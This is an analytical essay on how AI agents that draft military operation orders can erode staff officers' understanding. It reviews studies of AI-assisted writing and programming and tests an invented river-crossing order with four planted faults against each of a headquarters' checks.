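The best-known experiment on writing with a language model is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab. In it, 54 people wrote short essays on questions from a US college entrance test, with 20 minutes for each. One group of 18 could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third had no tools. All wore headsets that recorded brain activity. After each of three sessions, the researchers interviewed the writers and asked them to quote a sentence from what they had just written.

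| Session | Could not quote correctly: ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 2 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 3 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

Another passage of the paper gives 15 instead of 18 for the ChatGPT group in the first session. Either way, the improvement in the second session matters more to a headquarters than the poor start. By then the writers knew the question was coming, and most ChatGPT users could answer it. An officer preparing a decision briefing also expects questions, so the first session probably overstates how much that officer would forget. The first session may be a better guide to an officer who sends off an annex, expects no questions, and gets a call about it that evening.

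The writers' sense of ownership was a poor guide to what they remembered. After the first session, 9 of the 18 ChatGPT users said that the essay was entirely theirs, compared with 16 of the 18 who had no tools. If none of the ChatGPT users could quote their essays correctly, then those nine claimed full ownership of essays they couldn't quote. Similarly, a major may sincerely say "this is my plan" without knowing the plan well.

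Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the study in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They find the brain measurements hard to interpret, because weaker connectivity could reflect attention or motivation, and the study doesn't explain its statistics clearly. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

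They also object that being able to quote a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument. This objection matters more for staff work, because commanders don't want orders recited word for word. The interviewers asked the writers to summarise their main points, but the paper doesn't report how well the writers did.

A fourth session could have shown whether it helps to write without AI first. Eighteen participants returned, swapped conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. According to the paper's summary, those who moved from no tools to ChatGPT had better recall. But in the interview results, only one of those nine quoted correctly, compared with seven of the nine who moved the other way. As Stanković and colleagues point out, the results and the discussion contradict each other, so the session can't settle the question.

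Much larger studies exist, but they are about learning rather than drafting. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer, and later supervised tests found a lasting loss in what they retained. The analysis suggests that the effect also occurs outside laboratories, but it can't show what an officer knows about a particular plan.

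### Programs with planted errors

A computer program resembles an operation order more than an essay does, because its parts depend on one another and each has a purpose. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small program alone and another with a language model. For a third, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. The participants did not know about this test while they were writing.

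| Program | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Written by someone else | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood a program they had written with the model much better than one written by a stranger, though not quite as well as one they had written alone. An officer who directs an agent may similarly know the plan better than one who inherits a predecessor's slides. Using the model also saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the later search for errors. That makes it worthwhile for a small task, if missing a few more errors does little harm.

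The trade-off may be worse for a long order. Each program was a single short function, and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. The model also usually needed correcting on one of the tasks, and five participants said that their own mistakes during programming had taught them where to look for errors. A more reliable agent would give its user fewer chances to learn this way. The participants didn't use the time they saved for extra checking. Screen recordings show that 27 of them ran the tests on the program they wrote with the model, and 25 on the one they wrote alone.

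*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool closer to the agents in the staff college trial. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited the files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the excerpts included in the questions.

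The agent users had finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but scored much lower on the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 means the average chatbot user outscored about 79 percent of the agent users.

The agent users did worse at recognising what was in their code and at explaining what a part was for. The researchers did not find the same loss on questions about how the website would behave if a given snippet changed, which students could work out on the spot because the snippet was in front of them. The study included only three such questions per student, but the result is a useful warning for murder boards. An officer who answers a what-if question with the order open may only be good at reading orders. Asking what the second port is for, with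 the order closed, is a better test of whether the officer already knew the plan.

Students who knew more about web programming produced better websites with the chatbot, but not with the agent, which helped nearly everyone do well. The more knowledgeable students still understood their code better. Agents could similarly make differences in skill between captains harder to see in their papers.

In a final task, the students had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better overall because they started from better code, but the chatbot users did better once the researchers adjusted for this difference in starting code. When a plan has to change at short notice, a good draft can therefore make up for some lack of understanding, though the officer still has to find the right place to change it.

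Other experiments on programmers had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues summarise one in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI help scored lower on a later quiz than those who did not, especially if they had the AI write the code. In another experiment, with 21 participants, comprehension was about the same with and without AI.

### Habits that preserve understanding

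The easiest precaution is to tell officers that someone will question them without their slides. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, in which people could hand part of a memory task to a tool. Doing so helped them at the time but hurt them on a surprise memory test. When the researchers warned people about the test and made them use the tool anyway, the harm almost disappeared. The improvement among ChatGPT users in the MIT study is consistent with this, but neither the experiments nor the MIT study asked people to justify a choice. A warning may help an officer remember that the brigade lands on day five, but the officer still won't be able to explain why if nobody worked out a reason.

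Drafting something by hand first is a common recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before using AI, and Chapa and Cantu want them to compare their own analysis with the model's. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing supportive messages about mental health, one participant felt the most secure ownership after writing a reply alone and then having the AI strengthen it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts. It also cites earlier work in which people felt more ownership when the AI edited their text than when it wrote the text for them.

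The MIT interviews showed that people can feel they own a text without knowing it. The better argument for writing first is that an officer who has sketched the landing alone has already had to decide the order in which things must come ashore. The sketch also gives the officer something to compare with the agent's draft. The sketch should be substantial, since the War College team fixed on the AI's plan despite starting without it.

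How users instruct an agent may also affect how well they understand its work. In the web game experiment, the 25 students who pasted the requirements into the agent averaged 65 percent on the comprehension questions, while the nine who turned the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74 percent. The two groups had similar background knowledge. For the port landing, pasting the requirements would mean giving the agent the higher headquarters' order and asking for a plan. Technical instructions would tell it to land the port-opening unit first, hold the brigade until the quay is ready, and use the survey's unloading rate.

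The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent, and the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62 percent. Both groups were small, and the first group had known more to begin with. Even the first group scored below the chatbot users' average. Reviewing a landing order annex by annex is therefore worth doing, but it probably won't teach an officer as much as writing one would.

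The six students who asked the agent to explain its work averaged only 64 percent, but six people are too few to show that explanations are useless. Students with shorter code tended to understand it better, which gives some reason to ask an agent for a five-page order rather than a twenty-page one.

Checking the draft may also teach the officer what is in it. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 15 programmers in which those who repeatedly verified their work understood the code better. This could work for planners too. In the staff college's wargame, they changed the inputs and learned what the result depended on.

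Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that officers stop using AI as soon as they begin to lose their understanding of the plan, because a person will have to brief it and be responsible for the consequences. The rule is sound, but it is hard to notice when understanding starts to slip. In the experiment with planted errors, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of both programs equally. Their ratings still gave some indication of how quickly they found errors, so asking officers how well they know a draft is useful. A more reliable test is for the officer to close the file and explain the landing to a colleague who hasn't read it.

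Officers may also be mistaken about which parts they wrote. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A commander who asks which parts of a plan came from the agent should therefore check the answer against the saved record.

### From students to staff officers

In the main experiments, people worked alone on tasks that took less than an hour and had no consequences for anyone else. A division planner may work with a landing plan for days, brief it several times and watch units rehearse it, learning more about it each time. The civilian figures therefore probably underestimate how much the planner would know by the time of the operation. They may be more accurate for a fragmentary order that an agent drafts at 0300 and an exhausted officer sends out ten minutes later.

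Expertise should help as well. Students who knew more about web programming understood the code better, whether they used the agent or the chatbot. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), by two instructors at the Army's staff college, similarly argues that students need to understand planning well before they use AI to speed it up.

Seniority is a less certain protection. Among the people looking for planted errors, better programmers were faster, but each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5 percent more time per error. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that more senior students, and those with more AI experience, did not automatically use AI more responsibly. A colonel who knows port operations is likely to understand an agent's landing plan, but one who has only many years of staff experience may not.

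These findings are hardest to apply to a team. Fourteen officers can divide a plan among themselves and still answer most questions if they talk to one another. If they all use agents, each may assume that someone else has checked the unloading rate. If two officers replace the fourteen, the loss of people may do more harm than any loss of memory, because no one will have spent the day on fuel.

The time agents save could make up for some of this. The pair at the staff college finished three hours before the human staff. They could have spent one hour reading the source documents for the riskiest parts, one changing assumptions and rerunning the agents, and one answering questions from specialists. They would then have finished at about the same time as the human staff, with twelve fewer officers.

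## One agent-drafted order taken through every check

Consider an invented order. A brigade has to cross a river at dawn so that a division behind it can pass through and continue the attack. An AI agent at brigade headquarters drafts the order from the higher headquarters' order and the brigade's own files. The draft has four faults:

1. The supply annex provides 27,000 litres of fuel. The force has 120 vehicles, each burning 200 litres a day, so three days require 120 × 200 × 3 = 72,000 litres.
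2. The smoke that hides the crossing from the enemy ends at 0530, but the first boats leave at 0545.
3. The tanks are to use a civilian bridge. The plan assumes that the bridge can bear them and gives no source.
4. The higher headquarters wanted the crossing opened for the following division. In the draft, the brigade's purpose is to destroy the enemy at the river.

Army Times' *US troops practice water crossings after Russia's bloody failures* (2023) reports that at least 400 Russian soldiers died in May 2022 in a failed attack across the Siverskyi Donets river in Ukraine. The defenders destroyed four pontoon bridges with artillery and floating mines.

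Real AI drafts contain comparable errors. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe some in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their plans officer talked through the operation at a map for twenty minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted draft order. Over the planning cycle, the staff found wrong unit names, invented names for control measures, and time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. The captains don't say how many errors there were, and they could not know about any that everyone missed.

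That staff also had the advantage that several people knew what the order was supposed to contain, because the plans officer had built the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer.

The river-crossing order could be produced in the same way, with officers working out the crossing and the agent writing it up. The agent could also do the analysis, in which case no human works through the draft before the checks begin. The text and its faults are the same in both cases. In this example, all four faults are already in the plan when the staff first tests it, and the battalions do their own planning, so every check has a chance to catch them.

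### The fuel figure

Anyone who multiplies the three numbers can find the fuel error. At 24,000 litres a day, the fuel would last 27 hours. The feasibility test should catch this during planning, as should a red team or a logistics section that repeats the calculation before concurring.

An agent would probably catch it too, but an ordinary spreadsheet is a safer way to check the fuel because agents can be unreliable at surprising tasks. Nichols cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a 30-hour robotics task, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, name computational and geospatial reasoning as weaknesses of Donovan, the system that misled the War College team.

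Some officers would notice the error without doing the calculation. Curry (2022), in *Sustainment for Echelons Above Brigade Engineer Operations*, explains that the brigade's support battalion sets up refuelling points in the staging areas, while the bridge company's own fuel section usually supplies the rafts and bridging vehicles. When the support battalion's commander plans the deliveries, 27,000 litres will look like one day's fuel. The back brief or the supply rehearsal should therefore reveal the error. The confirmation brief probably won't, because the commander will have only just received the figure. If an agent plans the support battalion's deliveries, it may schedule exactly 27,000 litres, and the back brief will match the order.

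The staff can find this fault almost as easily without a human drafter. Even a murder board can still find it, since a briefer who has never seen the figure can work out how long the fuel lasts. It is harder to tell whether the figure is a mistake. A planner may have chosen 27,000 litres because tankers would refill the points on the second day, and someone who worked on the plan could say so at once. Without that person, the staff has to search the agent's saved record or plan the fuel again.

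### Fifteen minutes without smoke

The two times are in different annexes, and each looks sensible on its own. The fire support officer can confirm that the smoke ends at 0530 as planned, and the officer responsible for the movement table can confirm that the boats leave at 0545.

A reader can see the conflict only by comparing the times and knowing that the boats need the smoke. The U.S. Army's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings*, by Major Bruce Leuthold, an engineer planner, says that smoke and suppressing fire must be fully effective before the assault crossing starts. The smoke also needs time to build up. An agent given this rule could check every time in the order, and may well do so more reliably than a chief of staff working late at night.

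The rehearsal is the best place to catch the fault. When the director calls out 0530, the fire support officer removes the smoke marker. At 0545 the assault battalion's commander moves the boats into plain view of the enemy. The wargame would also show the fault if the staff played the crossing in short enough steps. A confirmation brief might reveal it, but only if somebody compares two leaders' answers.

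A murder board or a red team could ask why the smoke ends before the boats leave. If officers made the plan, one of them might remember that the staff delayed the boats from 0515 by half an hour at the scouts' request but didn't move the smoke. If no human worked through the draft, the staff can see the conflict just as easily but doesn't know which time is wrong. Extending the smoke may take ammunition that the artillery needs elsewhere, and sending the boats earlier may leave the scouts too little time.

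Leuthold's article suggests a way to make the fault less dangerous. In an exercise, the 1st Cavalry Division started each phase of a crossing when certain conditions were met, using the clock only as a guide. If the boats are ordered to leave once the smoke is effective, the assault commander will look for smoke before leaving, which provides a last check even if nobody understood the draft.

### The bridge

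Nothing else in the draft contradicts the bridge assumption, so the reader has to notice that a source is missing and know why it matters. Military engineers give vehicles and bridges a load class, and a vehicle should normally use only a bridge of at least its own class. Carmody and Robert (2025), in *Lessons Learned for Gap Crossing High MLC Vehicles*, put a fully loaded M1A2 SEPv3 Abrams tank at about class 120, so the brigade's engineer would want to know the bridge's class before a tank drove onto it. The assumption is also doubtful because, according to Army Times, the enemy often fortifies existing bridges heavily and rigs them for destruction.

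If the bridge is too weak, the tanks have to cross by raft. Under doctrine, a bridging platoon has three class 70 rafts. But Carmody and Robert report that in a test on the Ohio River, a raft with the heaviest load needed three boats to reach full speed, which leaves the platoon with enough boats for only two rafts. If the brigade has 30 tanks and each raft carries one at a time, each raft has to make 15 trips instead of 10, and the plan didn't allow time for any rafting.

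A red team that lists the plan's assumptions should find this one. The feasibility test and the wargame won't reveal it if the staff takes the bridge as given. The chief of staff may catch it if an engineer reads the draft before concurring. The confirmation brief comes too soon for most leaders to have thought about it. The tank battalion's commander may ask about the bridge in the back brief, and an engineer can object at the rehearsal when the tank markers reach it.

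The lack of a human drafter matters most for this fault. A planner who chose the bridge either considered its strength or can admit to not having done so. The murder board, the chief of staff and the commander at the decision briefing can all expose that gap by asking how the planner knows the bridge is strong enough. A briefer who only read the agent's draft can say that the plan assumes it is, and may cite a plausible load class that the agent supplied. The fault then comes to light only if a listener has outside knowledge or someone insists on a source and checks it. There may be no such person if the engineer section also reviewed the draft by giving it to an agent with the same files.

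### The changed purpose

The fourth fault is obvious to anyone who compares the draft with the higher headquarters' order, but not to someone who reads only the draft, because destroying an enemy force at a river is a reasonable aim for a brigade. Army doctrine, as quoted in Leuthold's U.S. Army article, treats a deliberate river crossing as part of a larger offensive. One force makes the assault, another holds the far bank, and a third breaks out.

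The difference matters if the enemy retreats. A battalion told to destroy the enemy will probably give chase, while one told to open the crossing should stay, secure the far bank and keep the roads clear for the following division.

An agent could compare the two purpose statements in seconds if it had both orders. A red team should make the same comparison, and so should the staff when it tests whether the plan accomplishes the mission. The wargame could reinforce the error, because a staff that judges the result by the wrong purpose will prefer the plan that kills more of the enemy. A chief of staff who knows the intent would notice the change. The battalion commanders will repeat the wrong purpose accurately in their confirmation briefs, so the brigade commander has to recognise that it is wrong. At the rehearsal, a liaison officer from the division that follows the brigade may expose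 the error by asking when the division's vehicles can start to cross.

The strongest safeguard is the brigade commander's back brief to the higher commander, who knows why the brigade is crossing and will notice if the reason given is wrong. This works no matter who drafted the order, as long as the brigade commander briefs what is in it.

For this fault, the commander's part in the planning matters more than the staff's. A brigade commander who argued over the mission statement will remember that the crossing was meant to benefit another unit, while one who approved an agent's restatement on a slide may remember only the restatement.

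### The checks compared

The table lists each fault under the kind of knowledge most likely to expose it. The drafter column applies only if officers worked through the plan.

| Check | Product: reading the draft | Drafter: questioning its author | Receiver: testing those who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan tests and wargame | Fuel, smoke, purpose | Bridge | None, unless battalion leaders take part |
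| Decision briefing | Purpose, if the commander remembers it | Fuel, bridge | None, unless battalion leaders advise |
| Red team | All four, if it demands sources | Smoke, bridge | None |
| Murder board | Fuel | Smoke, bridge, purpose | None |
| Chief-of-staff review | Smoke, purpose, and the bridge if an engineer reads the draft | Bridge | None |
| Confirmation brief | Purpose, if the commander remembers it | None | Smoke, if leaders explain how their tasks connect |
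| Back brief | None | None | Fuel, bridge, and the purpose when the brigade briefs the higher commander |
| Rehearsal | Smoke | None | Fuel, smoke, bridge, purpose |

If no human worked through the draft, the headquarters loses most of what is in the drafter column. The murder board loses the most, keeping only the fuel error. Each fault still appears in at least one other column, so a diligent headquarters could find all four.

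The losses are uneven, though. Many readers can find the fuel error, but catching the bridge error now depends on a red team that demands sources or on people who know about bridges and tanks. If the battalions also let agents write their plans, the back brief and the rehearsal will catch less too.

### When checks fail together

How much protection the eight rows of checks provide depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. The rates in the following calculation are illustrative.

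Suppose a headquarters uses three checks, and each misses half of all faults. If the checks are independent, all three will miss 12.5 percent of faults (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Now suppose that each check still misses half of all faults, but that in 40 percent of cases all three fail together because no one understands the draft. In the other 60 percent, each check misses one fault in six, so its overall miss rate is still half (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). The share of faults that gets past all three checks is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³, or about 40 percent.

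A headquarters that tested its checks one at a time would see no difference, since each catches half of the faults either way. The commander might expect about one fault in eight to reach the troops when two in five actually do. The result depends heavily on how often the checks fail together. If they do so in 20 percent of cases, about 24 percent of faults get past all three.

The bridge is the most likely case of such a joint failure. The murder board, the commander at the decision briefing and the chief of staff all ask the same major the same question, and the major doesn't know the answer. A fourth session of questions would barely lower the 40 percent. But a check that fails for unrelated reasons, such as sending an engineer to look at the bridge, would cut it to about 20 percent, even if that check also missed half of all faults.

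Human staffs have joint failures too, for example when everyone trusts the same outdated map, so the 12.5 percent figure was optimistic even for them. Using an agent to do the planning adds another shared cause of failure.

### A named officer for each annex

The Fort Polk captains want a single authoritative version of each document. They also want a headquarters, before it adopts AI tools, to name the people who validate each class of product. For the river crossing, the logistics officer would be responsible for the fuel annex and the engineer for the bridge. The Army has a similar rule for using language models to help write doctrine. Lawrence quotes an official, Creed, as saying that humans will review every line for accuracy, and that this requires people who "know their business".

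This check takes time from specialists, who may each have several annexes to review. They should catch the fuel error, and the bridge error too if the officer has to give a source for each assumption. The smoke error could survive, because two officers can each sign for an annex that is correct by itself, so somebody also has to answer for the combined timeline. These officers might not notice the changed purpose, which is in the main body of the order.

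The main objection is that a signature may mean very little. Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* reports Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that a person can remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on a machine. The risk is greater if the headquarters picks whoever is available to sign. The students Chapa and Cantu surveyed were most eager to use a model outside their own fields, and an infantry officer who signs for the bridge can add little knowledge of bridges to the order.

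### An intent written first

The Modern War Institute article would also prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent or choosing the decisive operation without explicit human validation. Under that rule, a commander could still approve wording that an agent produced. A stricter rule would have the commander write the intent by hand before the agent starts, the same order of work that Canter recommends for action officers.

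Everyone can compare the draft with the handwritten note. If the note reads "open the crossing for the division behind us", the chief of staff or an agent can spot the changed purpose straight away. The note doesn't help anyone check the fuel or the bridge, and it would help with the smoke only if the commander happened to mention it.

The commander can write the note quickly but may need much longer to think it through. An essay on campaign planning in War on the Rocks argues that deciding what deserves priority is a human function of command, and that the promised speed of AI can leave too little time for it. A rule that makes the agent wait protects some of that time. The commander could dictate the intent instead, since the captains found that planners think more naturally aloud than in finished prose. The transcript would work just as well for comparison.

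The main objection is that a commander can misread the higher headquarters' order too. The note would then carry the wrong purpose, and the draft would agree with it. An intent written early may also be out of date once the staff has studied the river. The commander should be free to change it, but only in a new note that gives the reason, so that readers can tell a deliberate change from one an agent introduced.

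### Questions without the tool

Briefers could also answer questions without access to the agent or its notes. The nearest published proposal comes from the Fort Polk captains, who tell staffs to assume their connection will fail and to rehearse planning without AI so that the headquarters can keep working under attack. Working without AI would also show a murder board what the briefer understands.

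Staff officers can answer some questions without preparation. A logistics officer who is asked how long 27,000 litres will last can multiply 120 by 200 and see the problem, and an engineer can explain what load class the tanks need. But if someone asks how anyone knows that the bridge meets that load class, the major may have to say that nobody does. The repair therefore recovers part of the drafter column, but not the reasons for choices that no human made.

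The exercise takes meeting time and study time, both scarce before a dawn attack. The main objection is that it may reward memory over judgement. An officer who looks up the correct load class is more useful to a commander than one who confidently recites the wrong figure. The board can allow for this by letting the officer use maps and source documents but not the agent's answers.

Nichols would deal with the lost connection differently. He wants commanders to run agents on models their units control and to qualify them on real missions, much as they would human subordinates. A unit with its own model would have less reason to practise planning without one. But Nichols accepts that an agent can't be held accountable as a person can, so the commander is still responsible for every risk and needs officers who can explain the plan. His experience with such agents comes from a hobby project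 he runs at home, which looks for underpriced computer hardware.

### Keeping the people who coordinate

The fourth repair concerns staffing. The War on the Rocks essay on AI and staffs argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates and is accountable for that information. It proposes that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters first. For the river crossing, the brigade would need fewer people to write annexes and prepare slides, but it would keep the engineer who knows bridges, the logistics officer who talks to the support battalion, and someone to check the smoke plan against the boat plan.

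This repair supports more of the checks in the table than the others do, because nearly every check needs someone with independent knowledge. It also places the heaviest burden on a headquarters, because more people need more vehicles and radios, which make the headquarters easier for the enemy to find and slower to move.

The main objection comes from people who want a much smaller staff. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the present structure a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, too slow for modern war and vulnerable to Chinese attacks on US decision networks. It favours small headquarters that use AI to cut decision time from days to minutes. Having staff who would catch the bridge error matters little if a missile destroys the headquarters before the order goes out.

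The War on the Rocks essay also argues for smaller, more dispersed headquarters, but the two positions differ over how far to go. The essay warns that cutting too deeply can leave a staff unable to absorb the loss of a section chief in a crisis. In the river crossing, a brigade with one engineer has nobody to question the bridge if that engineer is asleep or dead.

Officers have traditionally learned to judge an estimate by writing many of them. If agents take over that work, a headquarters that has an experienced engineer now may have no one to replace her in ten years. Small Wars Journal acknowledges that junior officers could lose skills by handing running estimates to a model, but argues that good use of AI frees them for harder work. That is plausible only if somebody gives them the harder work, such as finding out what the bridge can carry.
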